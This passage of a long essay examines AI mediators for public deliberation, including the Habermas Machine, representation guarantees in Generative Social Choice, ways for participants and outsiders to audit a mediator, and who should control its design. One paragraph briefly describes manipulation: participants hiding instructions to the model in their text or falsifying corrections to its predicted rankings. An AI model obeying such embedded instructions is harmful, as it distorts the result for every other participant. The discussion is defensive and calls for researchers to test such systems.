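Lazar and Manuali give two reasons to be cautious about approval. A statement may be popular because it is vague enough to hide a disagreement, and people might have endorsed a different set of statements more strongly. The second reason applies to the earlier example in which the model never wrote the compromise, because the residents did not know such a draft was possible and so could not notice that it was missing.

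Consider two other statements:

- The council should give 16-year-olds a greater say in local decisions and look into lowering the voting age.
- The council should keep the voting age at 18 and give 16-year-olds a greater say in other ways.

Suppose four of the five residents would endorse either statement if it were the only one they saw. The council will then hear that 80 per cent of the residents support whichever statement the mediator shows them, although the two point in opposite directions on the voting age. The need for approval limits the designer to texts the group would accept, but the designer can still choose among them. The range of acceptable texts will be wide if people's opinions are mild or the wording is loose.

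Some evidence suggests that participants' approval is a poor guide to the quality of a procedure. According to Revel and Pénigaud, participants in the Generative Social Choice study liked statements that came straight from a prompt about as much as those from the full method. Only the full method came with a mathematical guarantee of representation. Perhaps the guarantee was unnecessary because the prompted statements happened to represent people well. But participants also can't observe whether every other sizeable group got a statement that fits its view, which is what the guarantee concerns, because each can judge only whether a statement fits her own.

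Lazar and Manuali discuss another result from the same project. Of the participants, 84 per cent said the statement the system assigned to them on abortion policy captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", a high figure for such a divisive subject. Lazar and Manuali point to the other 16 per cent, and suspect that people would be more discriminating if more depended on the answer.

Revel and Pénigaud distinguish two things that a representation of public opinion should do. People should recognise themselves in it, and it should reflect judgements they have considered in the light of other people's values. Approval is direct evidence that people recognise themselves in a text, but much weaker evidence that the text reflects their considered judgements, since they can approve of it within seconds of reading it.

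Still, most people think election results mean something, even though every vote is a choice among limited options. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could also critique the winning statement, and the revisions seem to have reflected their critiques. For example, a resident who wants the voting age lowered to 16 only for local elections could ask for that. This makes critiques a decent safeguard against leaving out options that participants already know.

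Participants' approval protects them less well when a subject is new to them. Lazar and Manuali doubt that democratic politics suffers from a shortage of proposals, because an open debate will normally produce plenty. They mean this as a criticism of AI mediators, which would then have little to add, but it also suggests that a missing option is most dangerous when there has been little debate. People who have heard years of argument about the voting age will probably notice if a familiar compromise is missing. They are less likely to notice a gap when the question is how to regulate a technology they have only just heard of. In that case, their approval is better evidence of what they think of the options they were given than of which options they would have wanted.

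### Human chairs have the same power

Any person who runs a meeting can leave out an option or phrase it badly. Oleart and Palomo Hernández say that the biases of facilitators and translators can affect the outcome of the European panels. Facilitators and their assistants summarised and categorised the discussions in a large database. The organisers then pooled the groups' proposals and drew up the final list on which everyone voted. The two flying-club members who arranged the order of votes knew which aircraft they wanted, and a language model would not have that motive.

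The defence can also claim that a machine is easier to inspect than a human chair. An operator can save every draft and every predicted ranking, then run the same opinions through the mediator with one instruction changed, whereas nobody can ask a chair for the 60 drafts she discarded or hold the same meeting again with a different chair. Tessler and colleagues call the aggregation rule a "transparent lever". Before a consultation starts, residents could debate whether the rule should follow the majority or protect whoever would be unhappiest with the result, which is much easier than debating a chair's instincts.

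This is a strong argument for preferring some AI mediators to some human ones, but it depends on what people disclose. The accounts of the three AI consultations described earlier omit who wrote the prompts. The aggregation rule also covers only part of the process. Lazar and Manuali contrast a voting formula, which anyone can verify, with a model that writes statements and interprets preferences. The Habermas Machine combines the two, since a model fills in the ballots for its simulated elections.

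Human and AI mediators also differ in accountability. Lazar and Manuali argue that people can hold a human summariser responsible for mistakes, but not a language model. That is true of the model itself, but somebody chose it and wrote its instructions. Residents could hold those people responsible if they knew who they were, as they know who a human chair is because she is in the room.

The last part of the defence is that people may reject what the mediator proposes. This right is valuable if the council responds to a rejection by asking residents what was wrong with the statement, but it means little if the council simply publishes the less unpopular of two statements.

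Revel and Pénigaud explain why the council should treat the statement as a proposal. They argue that there is no collective will for the right procedure to discover. Reasonable procedures can produce different pictures of what a group wants, and each may be useful for finding a direction. The designer therefore can't be faulted for departing from the one correct statement, since there isn't one, but a convener also can't defend the statement as simply what the people want. Revel and Pénigaud oppose using such outputs as binding decisions or to justify political outcomes after the fact, and they want designers to make their choices explicit so that people can judge them and, where appropriate, consent to them.

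### What changes when the mediator is a machine

Many groups can now use the same design. Lazar and Manuali point out that human summarisers' biases tend to cancel out over many cases, while a single model's biases can spread much more widely.

Suppose a hundred towns consult their residents on the voting age, and each hires its own facilitator. A typical facilitator tilts the result by five percentage points, some towards votes at 16 and others against. If these tilts are unrelated, most of them cancel out, and the average across the towns will typically be off by only half a point. Now suppose all the towns use one AI mediator that always tilts the result by two points in favour of votes at 16. In any one town it is fairer than a typical facilitator, but the average across the towns is off by two points, four times as much as with separate facilitators.

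However, the human facilitators' tilts may be correlated, since many facilitators have similar educations and attend the same training courses. If the correlation were just 0.2, the average across the hundred towns would typically be off by about 2.3 points, slightly more than with the machine. Whether replication makes things worse therefore depends on how alike human facilitators are, and there seem to be no published figures on that.

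Replication also makes mistakes easier to find and correct. A two-point tilt would be impossible to detect in one small consultation but might show up across a hundred, and the designer could then fix it everywhere at once. The people most at risk are those whom the model consistently misinterprets, because they would get the same model in every town, with no chance of a more perceptive facilitator.

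Opacity is only partly new. Human chairs cannot fully explain their own judgements either, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. Some of a model's opacity is technical, because no one can say exactly why it produced a particular phrase. The rest is a choice, since DeepMind could release the weights of its two models and a council could publish its prompts. Critics who blame all of the opacity on the technology are too lenient on the people who keep this information private.

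The most important change from a human chair seems to be the distance between participants and the people who shape the mediator. A chair sits in the room, where members can interrupt her, appeal against a ruling or choose somebody else next time. The British volunteers whose ratings shaped the Habermas Machine in 2023 will never meet the people it might later serve, and a company whose chatbot drafts a statement for a town council may not know the council is using it. If residents reject the draft because it keeps presenting their conditional support as unconditional, the council may ask for another, but unless somebody reports the problem to the company, the next town to use the chatbot will encounter the same fault.

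## How can participants and outsiders check a mediator's work?

Participants can check what a mediator did with their own words, and outsiders can check whether another model, prompt or rule would have given a different result. Neither kind of check is well developed. Researchers have tested critique rounds with real participants and run a 200-person pilot of a method with a mathematical guarantee. Most other checks are proposals or have been tested only in simulations.

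### Checks by participants

Participants check the Habermas Machine's work mainly by critiquing its drafts, and in the experiments they judged the revised statements to be better. But before anyone can critique a draft, the personalised reward model has already predicted each participant's rankings for the simulated elections, and 60 of the 64 drafts have been discarded.

Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the rankings the model predicts for them, so that they can correct mistakes during the deliberation. A resident who wants votes at 16 only in local elections might see "votes at 16 in all elections" at the top of her predicted ranking and move it down. The system could also prompt her with a question when its prediction is uncertain.

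Nobody has tested this on the Habermas Machine, and checking every prediction would take too long. Participants spend about 15 minutes on a question, and they would have to read 64 drafts, which come to about 8,000 words at the typical length of the machine's statements. The system could show each person only the predictions that might change the winner, but then the designer would be deciding which mistakes people can notice.

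Links from a summary to the original comments are easier to use. Talk to the City and Sensemaker both provide them, so readers can check whether anyone made a point that appears in the summary. Because these links don't show what the summary left out, Zaghouani proposes links in both directions. A resident could then also start from her own comment and see which parts of the statement it influenced, if any.

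Similar wording in a comment and a clause doesn't prove that the comment had influence, because the model might have written the same clause anyway. Zaghouani proposes removing the comment, generating the text again and checking whether the clause changes. Removing comments one at a time could mislead. If forty residents ask for a bus to the polling station, the draft will still include the bus when any one comment is removed, and all forty people will seem to have had no influence. Drafts also vary by chance, so the system would need to generate several with the comment and several without it.

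Finding a mistake is useful only if someone has to respond to it. Under Zaghouani's proposal, each participant could challenge three clauses per round, or up to about five if they belonged to an underrepresented group. The system would offer two or three new wordings for each challenged clause, and a human facilitator would handle any remaining disputes. Facilitators could veto any text if they gave reasons. Participants could force a reconsideration if enough of them objected, for example 20 per cent.

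Zaghouani illustrates this with an invented consultation on transport, in which 12 of 200 people want wheelchair-accessible vehicles but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". One of the twelve challenges the clause and chooses a better wording. If the new wordings had been no better, the twelve could not have forced a reconsideration without help from others, because they are only 6 per cent of the group. The scheme is still only a proposal.

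Some tools already let people correct the themes of a discussion during the discussion itself. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a consultant's blog post, describes a Dutch product called Dembrane. People talk in small groups and record themselves on their phones. The software transcribes the conversations, picks out themes and can produce an analysis before anyone leaves, so participants can dispute it while they still remember what they meant. The company claims almost 3,000 projects in two years, which suggests that people use the tool but doesn't measure how often their corrections improve the analysis. Consultation Guru adds that an accurate analysis doesn't make an unrepresentative group representative.

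Participants are also better at judging what happened to their own comments than what happened to everyone's. In the charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues, the main reason people gave for preferring an AI facilitator was that it made the discussion more inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation.

### Checking a statement about a thousand people

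In a group of five, a resident could compare the mediator's statement with everyone's opinions in a couple of minutes, if the operator let her see them. A thousand opinions of the same average length come to 65,000 words, or more than four hours of reading. Hardly anyone would read them all, and those who did would struggle to keep a thousand views in mind while judging one paragraph. Tessler and colleagues point out that it is already hard to tell whether such a statement is based on opinions the model made up.

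They take two possible remedies from research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. One is to have a model point out possible flaws in the statement. They cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people found more flaws in summaries when a model helped them. But a critic built on the same model as the mediator may miss the same flaws.

The other remedy is to divide the job into parts small enough for people to check. Under the plan described earlier, the mediator would write a statement for each of 100 tables of ten people, then one for each of ten clusters of tables, then one for the whole group. Tessler and colleagues call this approach hierarchical aggregation and say it still needs testing. Each of the 111 statements would be based on ten short texts, so a resident could check her own table's statement in a few minutes.

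Even if every merge is reasonable, the final statement can be wrong. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents would accept votes at 16 only for people who have taken a civics course, and one of them sits at each table. A table's statement can fairly leave out a condition that one person in ten cares about. But if all the tables leave it out, nobody at the next level learns that 100 people wanted it. If the same 100 people had filled ten tables, ten statements would have included the condition.

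Small majorities can add up in a similar way. If each merge follows the majority of its ten inputs, a proposal can win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is 216 people out of 1,000. A case this extreme is very unlikely with random seating, but it shows why whoever assigns the seats has some power over the result.

Mistakes in the text also pass to the next level. If the model drops the words "only if" at one table, the support looks unconditional at the next level. If it adds a proposal that nobody made, the proposal looks like the residents' own. The people at the table can catch both errors if they check the statement before the merge. They are less likely to notice a slight slant that the model gives to all 111 statements, since each one may look acceptable by itself.

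It might help to send a list of omitted points to the next level with each statement, so that somebody would notice if many tables had left out the same point. The organisers would also have to decide who ranks the drafts on a table's behalf at the higher levels.

### A guarantee of representation

Another approach is to prove that a procedure will represent people, then measure how well a language model carries out the steps the proof relies on. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) does this for a procedure that returns a slate of statements, which may contradict one another.

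Suppose there are n people and the slate has k statements. Each person is matched with one statement, and each statement has n/k people, give or take rounding. Let uᵢ(a) be person i's rating of how well statement a captures their view, and let w(i) be the statement matched with person i. The slate satisfies *balanced justified representation* if there is a way of matching people with statements such that no group S, statement a and rating t meet all three of these conditions:

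- S has at least n/k members.
- uᵢ(a) ≥ t for everyone in S.
- uᵢ(w(i)) < t for everyone in S.

With 100 people and five statements, n/k is 20. The definition rules out 20 people all being left with statements they rate below 5 when they would all rate the same statement, *a*, at 5 or higher. Because *a* can be any possible statement, including one that nobody has written, the guarantee covers missing compromises that participants' approval cannot reveal.

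The guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because one satisfied member in a group of 20 is enough to prevent a violation. If exactly 20 people share a view, 19 of them may still be matched with statements they rate lower than the guarantee requires. If 35 people share it, at least 16 must be satisfied, since otherwise at least 20 would be unsatisfied, which would violate the guarantee.

The procedure uses two kinds of language model query. A *discriminative query* is a request to predict how a given person would rate a given statement. A *generative query* is a request for a new statement that suits part of a group as well as possible. It specifies the group and a number r, and the goal is a statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible.

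Suppose six residents need a slate of two statements, so each statement should represent three people. To keep the example small, assume only three statements are possible and the residents would rate them from 0 to 6 as follows.

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve | Fay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the voting age to 16 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Keep the voting age at 18 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 2.8 |
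| Give young people more of a say | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

A mediator that picks the statement with the highest average rating would choose the third, which leaves the voting age open. The procedure of Fish and colleagues starts with a generative query for all six residents, with r set to 3, which picks the statement whose third-highest rating is greatest. The third-highest ratings for the three statements are 6, 5 and 4, so it picks "Lower the voting age to 16". Discriminative queries identify Ana, Ben and Cal as the people who like that statement best, and the procedure assigns them to it and sets them aside. Among Dee, Eve and Fay, the third-highest ratings are 0, 5 and 4, so "Keep the voting age at 18" completes the slate.

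If the slate had instead paired the first statement with the third, it would have failed the test because Dee, Eve and Fay, who are half the group, all rate "Keep the voting age at 18" at 5 or more and both statements on that slate at 4 or less.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a group of at least n/k people all rate some statement at t or higher, but the procedure matches each of them with a statement they rate below t. At the start of the round in which the procedure first sets aside one of them, the whole group was still available, so the generative query could have returned their statement. The statement it did return must therefore have had at least n/k ratings of t or higher. The procedure sets aside only the people who like the chosen statement best, so the group member it set aside must have rated that statement at t or higher, which contradicts the assumption.

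### How well a language model can keep the promise

The proof assumes that the model answers both kinds of query perfectly. To test a real model, Fish and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o predict how 100 Americans had rated statements on abortion policy. They gave it each person's written answers and ratings of four other statements. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two actual ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time.

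The generative query was harder. GPT-4o was good at writing a statement for people who broadly agreed but struggled to identify them, so the researchers used clustering to find these groups. They could not measure how far the statements fell short of the best possible ones, because nobody knows what those are.

In August 2024, the researchers used the full procedure to turn 100 people's opinions into five statements, then asked another 100 people to rate them. For comparison, the second group also rated five statements that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt. For each set of five, the researchers matched 20 people with each statement, choosing the matches that gave the highest average rating.

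| Result | Full procedure | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Captured my view "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| Captured my view "excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Captured my view less than "well" | 1 | 3 |

The full procedure did only slightly better than the prompt alone. Fish and colleagues also looked for violations by testing each slate against the other slate's statements. The largest group with a common complaint had five people for the full procedure and nine for the prompt, fewer than the 20 needed for a violation. This is encouraging, but they could test each slate against only five alternatives, while the guarantee covers every possible statement. Abortion may also be an easy subject, since many people have settled views on it. Participants also typically spent 26 minutes on the survey, whereas those in DeepMind's 2022 study had five minutes to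 write an opinion.

A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), shows how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. The model's predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β points, its new statements can fall short by δ points, and it may find only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best statement would have. Under these conditions, a modified procedure still gives a guarantee, but only to groups 1/γ times as large, and only against shortfalls of more than 2β + δ points. Groups must be even larger if the model's estimates of statement length are also wrong.

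With β = 1, δ = 0 and γ = 0.8, a group that would otherwise need 20 members needs 25, and the procedure can leave all of them two points worse off, a large loss on a seven-point scale, without violating its guarantee. The measured error of 0.93 cannot simply replace β, because it is an average and β is the largest error allowed. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no procedure relying on such predictions can guarantee a smaller shortfall than 2β + δ.

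The researchers tested their version on drug reviews and on comments by 41 people from a Polis conversation in Bowling Green. It got higher average scores than simpler methods, but between 5 and 19 per cent of the alternative statements they tried still revealed a violation. These scores also came from GPT-4o, not from the people who had written the texts. The researchers used a different prompt for scoring so that the system would not be judged by its own predictions. The correlation between the two sets of predictions was fairly low, so at least one set must be a poor measure of what people think.

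Fish and colleagues propose a check they call "trust, but verify", which does not rely on the model's predictions. Participants would vote on the slate and on statements written by other participants. If any of those statements revealed a violation, the organisers would reject the slate. This would give participants the final say, but voting would be a lot of work in a large group. Each person might have to rate about 100 statements in a group of 100, and about 1,000 in a group of 1,000.

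A simpler option is to select from what people have already written. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies a related guarantee to the ranking of online comments. In experiments with comments about campus protests from the survey tool Remesh, enforcing the guarantee made the top comments much more representative without reducing other measures of conversation quality. When people have voted on all the comments, outsiders can check such a guarantee without a language model.

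None of these guarantees covers which question is asked or who takes part. A slate can represent everyone's views on the voting age even if most of them would rather have discussed bus fares, and it can perfectly represent 100 volunteers who are unlike the rest of the town.

### Checks by outsiders

An outsider can check a mediator most directly by putting the same opinions through a different model or prompt. Because drafts vary by chance, the outsider should first run the original setup many times to measure that variation. Suppose a call for civics lessons appears in 18 of 20 statements under the original prompt and in 6 of 20 under a new one that seems just as reasonable. The council would then know that the prompt strongly affected what it read.

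A rerun need not be expensive. Zaghouani estimates that the computing for a consultation with 5,000 participants would cost about $80, including the tests that remove comments. Getting the original opinions and instructions is harder. A rerun also can't show the council which version is fairer, or how people would have criticised a draft they never saw. Zaghouani recommends using human raters to judge fairness, because language models tend to overrate the work of other models.

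How much outsiders can do depends on what the operator and designer publish.

| Published material | What outsiders can do with it | What they still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Code and ballots | Recount the votes or try another aggregation rule | Why the model wrote the drafts it did |
| Prompts and settings | Read the instructions and test others | How the company's training affects the text |
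| Logs of drafts, predictions and edits | Find rejected drafts and see who changed what | Decisions that people made outside the system |
| Model weights | Run the same model on the same or new opinions | Why it chose a particular phrase |

Publishing a mediator's code can still leave much of the mediator closed. Boehmer and colleagues published their code, so anyone can read how it builds a slate, but it sends its queries to GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI has not released. If OpenAI withdraws the version they used, nobody will be able to repeat the process exactly. DeepMind likewise released the questions and rankings but not its two trained models. A council that wants others to be able to repeat its consultation could use a model with public weights and keep a copy of the exact version.

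Logs are useful for audits but can expose participants. In a small town, people may recognise a neighbour's opinion even without a name, and Zaghouani warns that tracing each clause to its sources could make people less candid. The proposal would let participants choose how much others can see, and would delete unnecessary data afterwards. An independent auditor could read the full logs in confidence and publish only the findings, although their independence would depend partly on who appointed them.

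Zaghouani suggests using software for some of the auditing, to check that every clause has a likely source and that every challenge received a reply on time. A council could pass both checks while sending useless replies, so the proposal also includes surveys asking participants whether anyone addressed the substance of their complaint.

### Rules that anyone can recompute

Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, would go further and keep language models out of selecting which arguments voters see. They consider a large online poll in which people submit arguments and each voter reads a few before voting. Whoever chooses those few has a good deal of influence, and if a trained model chooses them, a voter who suspects that it neglects her side cannot prove it.

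One proposal is a published rule that ranks arguments by how many people endorse them and by the links people draw between arguments that support or rebut each other. The ranking does not depend on who wrote an argument or on any interpretation of its text. Anyone can recompute the result from public records, and each voter can change the weight given to different kinds of link. A language model may still label the reasons in an argument when someone submits it, because the author can see and correct the label before anyone else reads the argument.

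Syed and colleagues tested this in about 17,000 simulated runs, with software agents in place of voters. On average, the selected arguments covered a share of the available reasons three or four percentage points below the highest any method could have reached, so a more sophisticated but opaque system could have done only slightly better on that measure. But when all the simulated authors gave proper reasons, choosing arguments at random covered as many reasons as the rule did. The rule did better than random selection when some authors gave no reasons, or when the researchers also counted how early in the list each reason appeared.

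They hold that a mediator whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct is unsuitable for a binding decision, however good its statements are, just as an accurate vote count would be unacceptable if nobody could audit it. This argument is strong when the vote is binding, but weaker for consultations like those in Bowling Green and Camden, where officials treated the result as advice. A rule that only selects existing arguments also can't draft a compromise, and drafting compromises is the main reason to use a system like the Habermas Machine.

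Even when the rule is published, an organisation that runs the server alone can delay or leave out some of the records. Syed and colleagues therefore want each participant's computer to keep its own copy of the records and apply the rule itself. They show how their design could fit an existing open-source platform that works this way.

### Participants who exploit what they learn

Disclosure also helps people who want to manipulate the result. In the earlier example, three residents rank the statements A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so B wins a Borda count by seven points to six. If one of A's supporters dishonestly ranks B last, B drops to six points and ties with A. If two do, A wins. To plan this, they need to know that the system uses a Borda count and have some idea of how the others will vote.

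Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, studied how hard it is to learn to manipulate a vote. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, to vote dishonestly in simulated elections under eight voting methods. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. Each network knew its own preferences and had partial information about the other voters' preferences, such as how many voters ranked each candidate first.

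The networks learned to exploit the Borda count even with limited information. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, was much harder to exploit without full information. Minimax and Split Cycle, which compare candidates in pairs, were the most resistant overall. Holliday and colleagues did not test the Schulze method, but they note that it always chooses from the Split Cycle winners. This gives some reason to expect it to be fairly resistant too, though closely related methods can still behave differently.

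An AI mediator gives participants more ways to cheat than an ordinary ballot does. A participant could exaggerate her opinion so that the reward model predicts she will reject any compromise, or hide an instruction to the model in her text. If the system lets her correct its prediction of her ranking, she could also replace an accurate prediction with a false one that serves her better, and the operator could not tell this from an honest correction. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes people are sincere. They expect that some people might learn through repeated use to manipulate it, even without understanding how it works, and they call for researchers to test for this by attacking such systems.

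Keeping the rule secret would therefore give only partial protection and would stop honest participants from checking the result. A better defence is a rule that still works when people know it. In simulations by Syed and colleagues, a coordinated group flooded the poll with arguments that all gave the same reason. The share of reasons that voters saw fell from 81 to 34 per cent under a simple version of the published rule, and to 44 per cent under a version that adjusted for the number of authors behind the arguments. When the group tried to get round the adjustment by signing one another's links, it lost influence. The adjustment helped, but voters still saw only about half as many reasons as they would have without the attack.

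The timing of disclosure can also limit manipulation. A council could publish the prompts and the aggregation rule before the consultation, so that residents can object to them, and withhold the rankings until voting closes. Residents would then know how the system worked when they voted, but would have to guess how others had ranked the drafts.

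## Who should have authority over the mediator's design?

Tessler and colleagues asked in 2026 who should be responsible for training and deploying an AI mediator, but left the question open. They wrote that it should be settled before anyone uses such a system in practice, along with how to keep the mediator secure and how to protect the privacy of people who give it sensitive opinions.

Few organisations can train a mediator, but deploying one mostly requires the authority to decide which question it handles, which rule picks the winner and who may change the prompt. A body can have that authority without being able to build a mediator. For example, election officials may buy counting machines from a company, but the company does not decide how votes turn into seats.

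Ideally, whoever makes these decisions would understand them, have no stake in the outcome, answer to the people affected, and cost no more than an ordinary council can afford. None of the obvious candidates meets all four conditions.

### Developers, governments and independent bodies

The developer understands the system best and can spread the cost of a good design over hundreds of consultations. It usually has no stake in whether 16-year-olds vote. But it answers to its owners and customers, not to the residents. Palomo Hernández agrees with the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh that responsible development cannot depend on designers' good faith and needs policies that push companies towards tools that benefit democracy. He concludes that the design of technology for political processes is a political question, which people should decide democratically.

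Voters can remove the convening government, but it also tends to have the largest stake in the result. A council that has already announced its support for votes at 16 could read the residents' opinions and then choose whichever aggregation rule produces the statement it wants. Some councils would also lack the expertise to question a supplier's predictions as Camden did.

An independent public body could keep the design away from both. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, recommends something similar for deliberations run by people. Its 2020 report on citizen participation, *Catching the Deliberative Wave*, advises public authorities to have an arm's-length coordinating team run the process, with the final say on how it works. The report adds that a board whose members hold different viewpoints may need to oversee the team. A council that followed this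 advice with an AI mediator could still set the question, but an outside team would choose the prompts and the aggregation rule.

People might also trust such a body more. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to address guardrails for AI. Democrats and independents had much less trust in the federal government, which Rose thinks is probably because Republicans held the majorities in Washington. The survey was about AI in general, but a mediator that belongs to a council run by one party could easily meet the same suspicion.

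Independence also has drawbacks, since residents cannot vote out an expert commission and somebody has to appoint it. Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, addresses a different problem, the speed of AI development, by proposing a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. A town could not afford an assembly for every consultation. A national assembly could approve one mediator for many towns, which would spread the cost, but any slant the assembly missed would then affect all of those towns.

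### Participants as designers

Participants could decide the mediator's rules themselves, by deliberating about them before they deliberate about the question. They would not need to understand language models to do this, since most people can follow the earlier example of a divisive draft and a moderately popular one and say which draft a group should adopt. They are less likely to have a useful opinion on whose ratings the reward model should learn from.

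The timing of the vote on the mediator's rule matters a good deal. Suppose everybody knows that three of the five residents want votes at 16 and two do not. If they now vote on whether the mediator should follow the majority or protect the unhappiest member, each side has a reason to pick the rule that helps it. The three will win that vote and then get the statement they want. If the residents choose a rule before they know the question, or choose one rule for the next ten questions, nobody can be sure whom it will favour, so they have to judge it on its merits.

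Deliberating about rules also takes time. The members of DeepMind's virtual citizens' assembly met for a total of three hours, so an hour on the rules would have used a third of that time. A separate panel could settle the rules once for the whole town, but later participants would work under rules chosen by other people.

Even a group that designs its own mediator may leave out people with a claim to be heard. For example, five adult residents might choose a rule for a discussion of the voting age without consulting any 16-year-olds. Palomo Hernández takes from the philosopher Mathias Risse the principle that decisions about such technology should reflect the needs of everyone it affects, including those who never use it.

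In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public voted on rules for a chatbot, but the sponsors decided nearly everything about how the vote worked. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for the chatbot's behaviour and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a model on the principles with wide support. The public had some influence, because the resulting list overlapped only partly with the one Anthropic had written for its own chatbot. But the sponsors chose the platform and the participants, wrote the seed statements, set the moderation rules, and merged and reworded the public's statements to suit the training method.

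### A choice of mediators

A group could choose among several mediators instead of designing one. Three organisations might each run their own mediator on the same five opinions, and the residents would pick one of the three statements. The residents would need no technical knowledge, and a developer whose mediator kept distorting people's views might lose customers.

Building a rival tool is also becoming easier. At an event in August 2026, Audrey Tang said that people who used to depend on tools made by others can now tell an AI agent what they need and have a better tool overnight (SayIt, *Platform Originals*, 2026). Tang's example was subtitling software, which is much simpler to judge than a mediator.

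Choosing mediators by their statements rewards those that are best at pleasing majorities. If three of five residents prefer a text that ignores the other two, the mediator that wrote it wins, regardless of any rule the designer built in to protect minorities. Somebody also has to decide which mediators may compete. Three products that rely on the same commercial language model would offer less choice than they appear to.

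Comparing the statements may therefore be more useful than choosing between them. If the statements from three separately designed mediators all include civics lessons as a condition residents want, the council has more reason to believe it than if only one does. If the statements conflict, the council knows to go back to the original opinions.

### Personal AI delegates

Another proposal gives each participant control over part of the design. On Habermolt, a public website that researchers set up to study the idea, each user has an AI agent that interviews her and keeps a written memory of her views. The agent can then join discussions without her, at intervals she sets. It writes an opinion on her behalf, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The Schulze method then picks a winner from the rankings. Users can edit anything their agents have written. They can also connect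 an agent they run themselves, with a different language model and prompt.

A resident who thinks one model keeps missing the word "only" in her opinions could switch to another. This gives a single participant more control than any other system discussed here, but the early results suggest that people rarely use it. According to *Habermolt*, only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with their opinions, or they may never have checked them.

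The agents' opinions also tended to sound alike. *Habermolt* reports how similar the opinions within a discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, against 0.649 for those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic, though the comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Agents that users had connected themselves scored 0.747, so bringing a different agent did not add variety. *Habermolt* suggests that the sameness may be a general property of how language models answer such questions. If so, a resident who changes models might gain less independence than she expects.

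The platform's designers also keep a good deal of control. They wrote the interview and chose the voting rule. When somebody adds a statement to a discussion, the software places it in the middle of every existing ranking until each agent next checks in, so the platform temporarily fills in part of everyone's ballot.

The researchers also tested how much the prompt matters. For each of ten discussions, they had a model write one statement from all the opinions using a plain prompt and another using a prompt that asked it to be specific. Two other language models rated how concrete the statements were on a scale from 1 to 5. Asking for specificity raised the average from 1.8 to 3.9 according to one judge and from 1.4 to 2.9 according to the other. The judges disagreed about which statements represented users better. Judging from each user's point of view, one preferred the specific version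 in 26 per cent of the clear cases and the other in 87 per cent. Asking the users themselves would have been a better test.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, by contrast, argues for assistance over delegation. It proposes that AI should make it easier for people to take part, without substituting a machine's judgement for their own choice. The paper directly criticises liquid democracy, in which voters can hand their votes to other people, but the argument also applies to software delegates. If most users never check what their agents write, the authority they gain from controlling those agents is mostly nominal.

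### The regress argument

Someone has to set up all of these arrangements. If participants deliberate about the aggregation rule, somebody decides which rules they compare and who explains them. If they deliberate about that first, somebody designs that discussion too. The objection can take the form of three premises:

1. Whoever designs a deliberation has power over its result.
2. This power is legitimate only if the people subject to it have approved the design in a fair deliberation.
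3. Any deliberation in which they approve it also has a designer.

Together, the two premises require an endless series of deliberations, each approving the next, so no mediator could be legitimate. The same reasoning would rule out parliaments and citizens' assemblies, since no group has approved all its procedures by procedures it had already approved. This suggests that the second premise is too strong. Even without it, a group would still have to decide when to stop seeking approval for its procedures.

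One answer is to stop at a procedure so simple that everyone understands it, such as a majority vote. There is a good argument for this when the vote is between two options. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for such votes that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets extra support for an option break a tie in its favour and never count against it. A group that accepts these conditions doesn't need another deliberation to choose its voting rule.

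The proof does not cover three or more options, where the order of votes can matter a great deal, as the flying-club example showed. A group could reduce its decisions about the mediator to yes-or-no questions, such as "May the operator change the prompt after we start?" This would make the designer's influence easier to see but would not remove it, because somebody would still have to write the questions. A majority vote would also let the majority choose the rule that favours it, as in the example of the five residents.

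The group could also put a human chair in charge of the mediator. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could use a tool like the Habermas Machine to produce drafts and edit them before the group sees them. The group would then have a person to hold responsible. The arrangement works only if the chair has time to read the original opinions. Otherwise she may approve whatever the mediator drafts and take the blame for it.

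Another solution is to make the choices reversible. On this view, people need not approve a design in advance as long as they can challenge it later, which weakens the second premise. This idea resembles the principle of reflexivity that Palomo Hernández takes from Habermas. A heading in the SayIt transcript of the event with Tang gives a similar rule for AI in general, which is to experiment freely where things are reversible and to add testing, accountability and institutional constraints where they are not.

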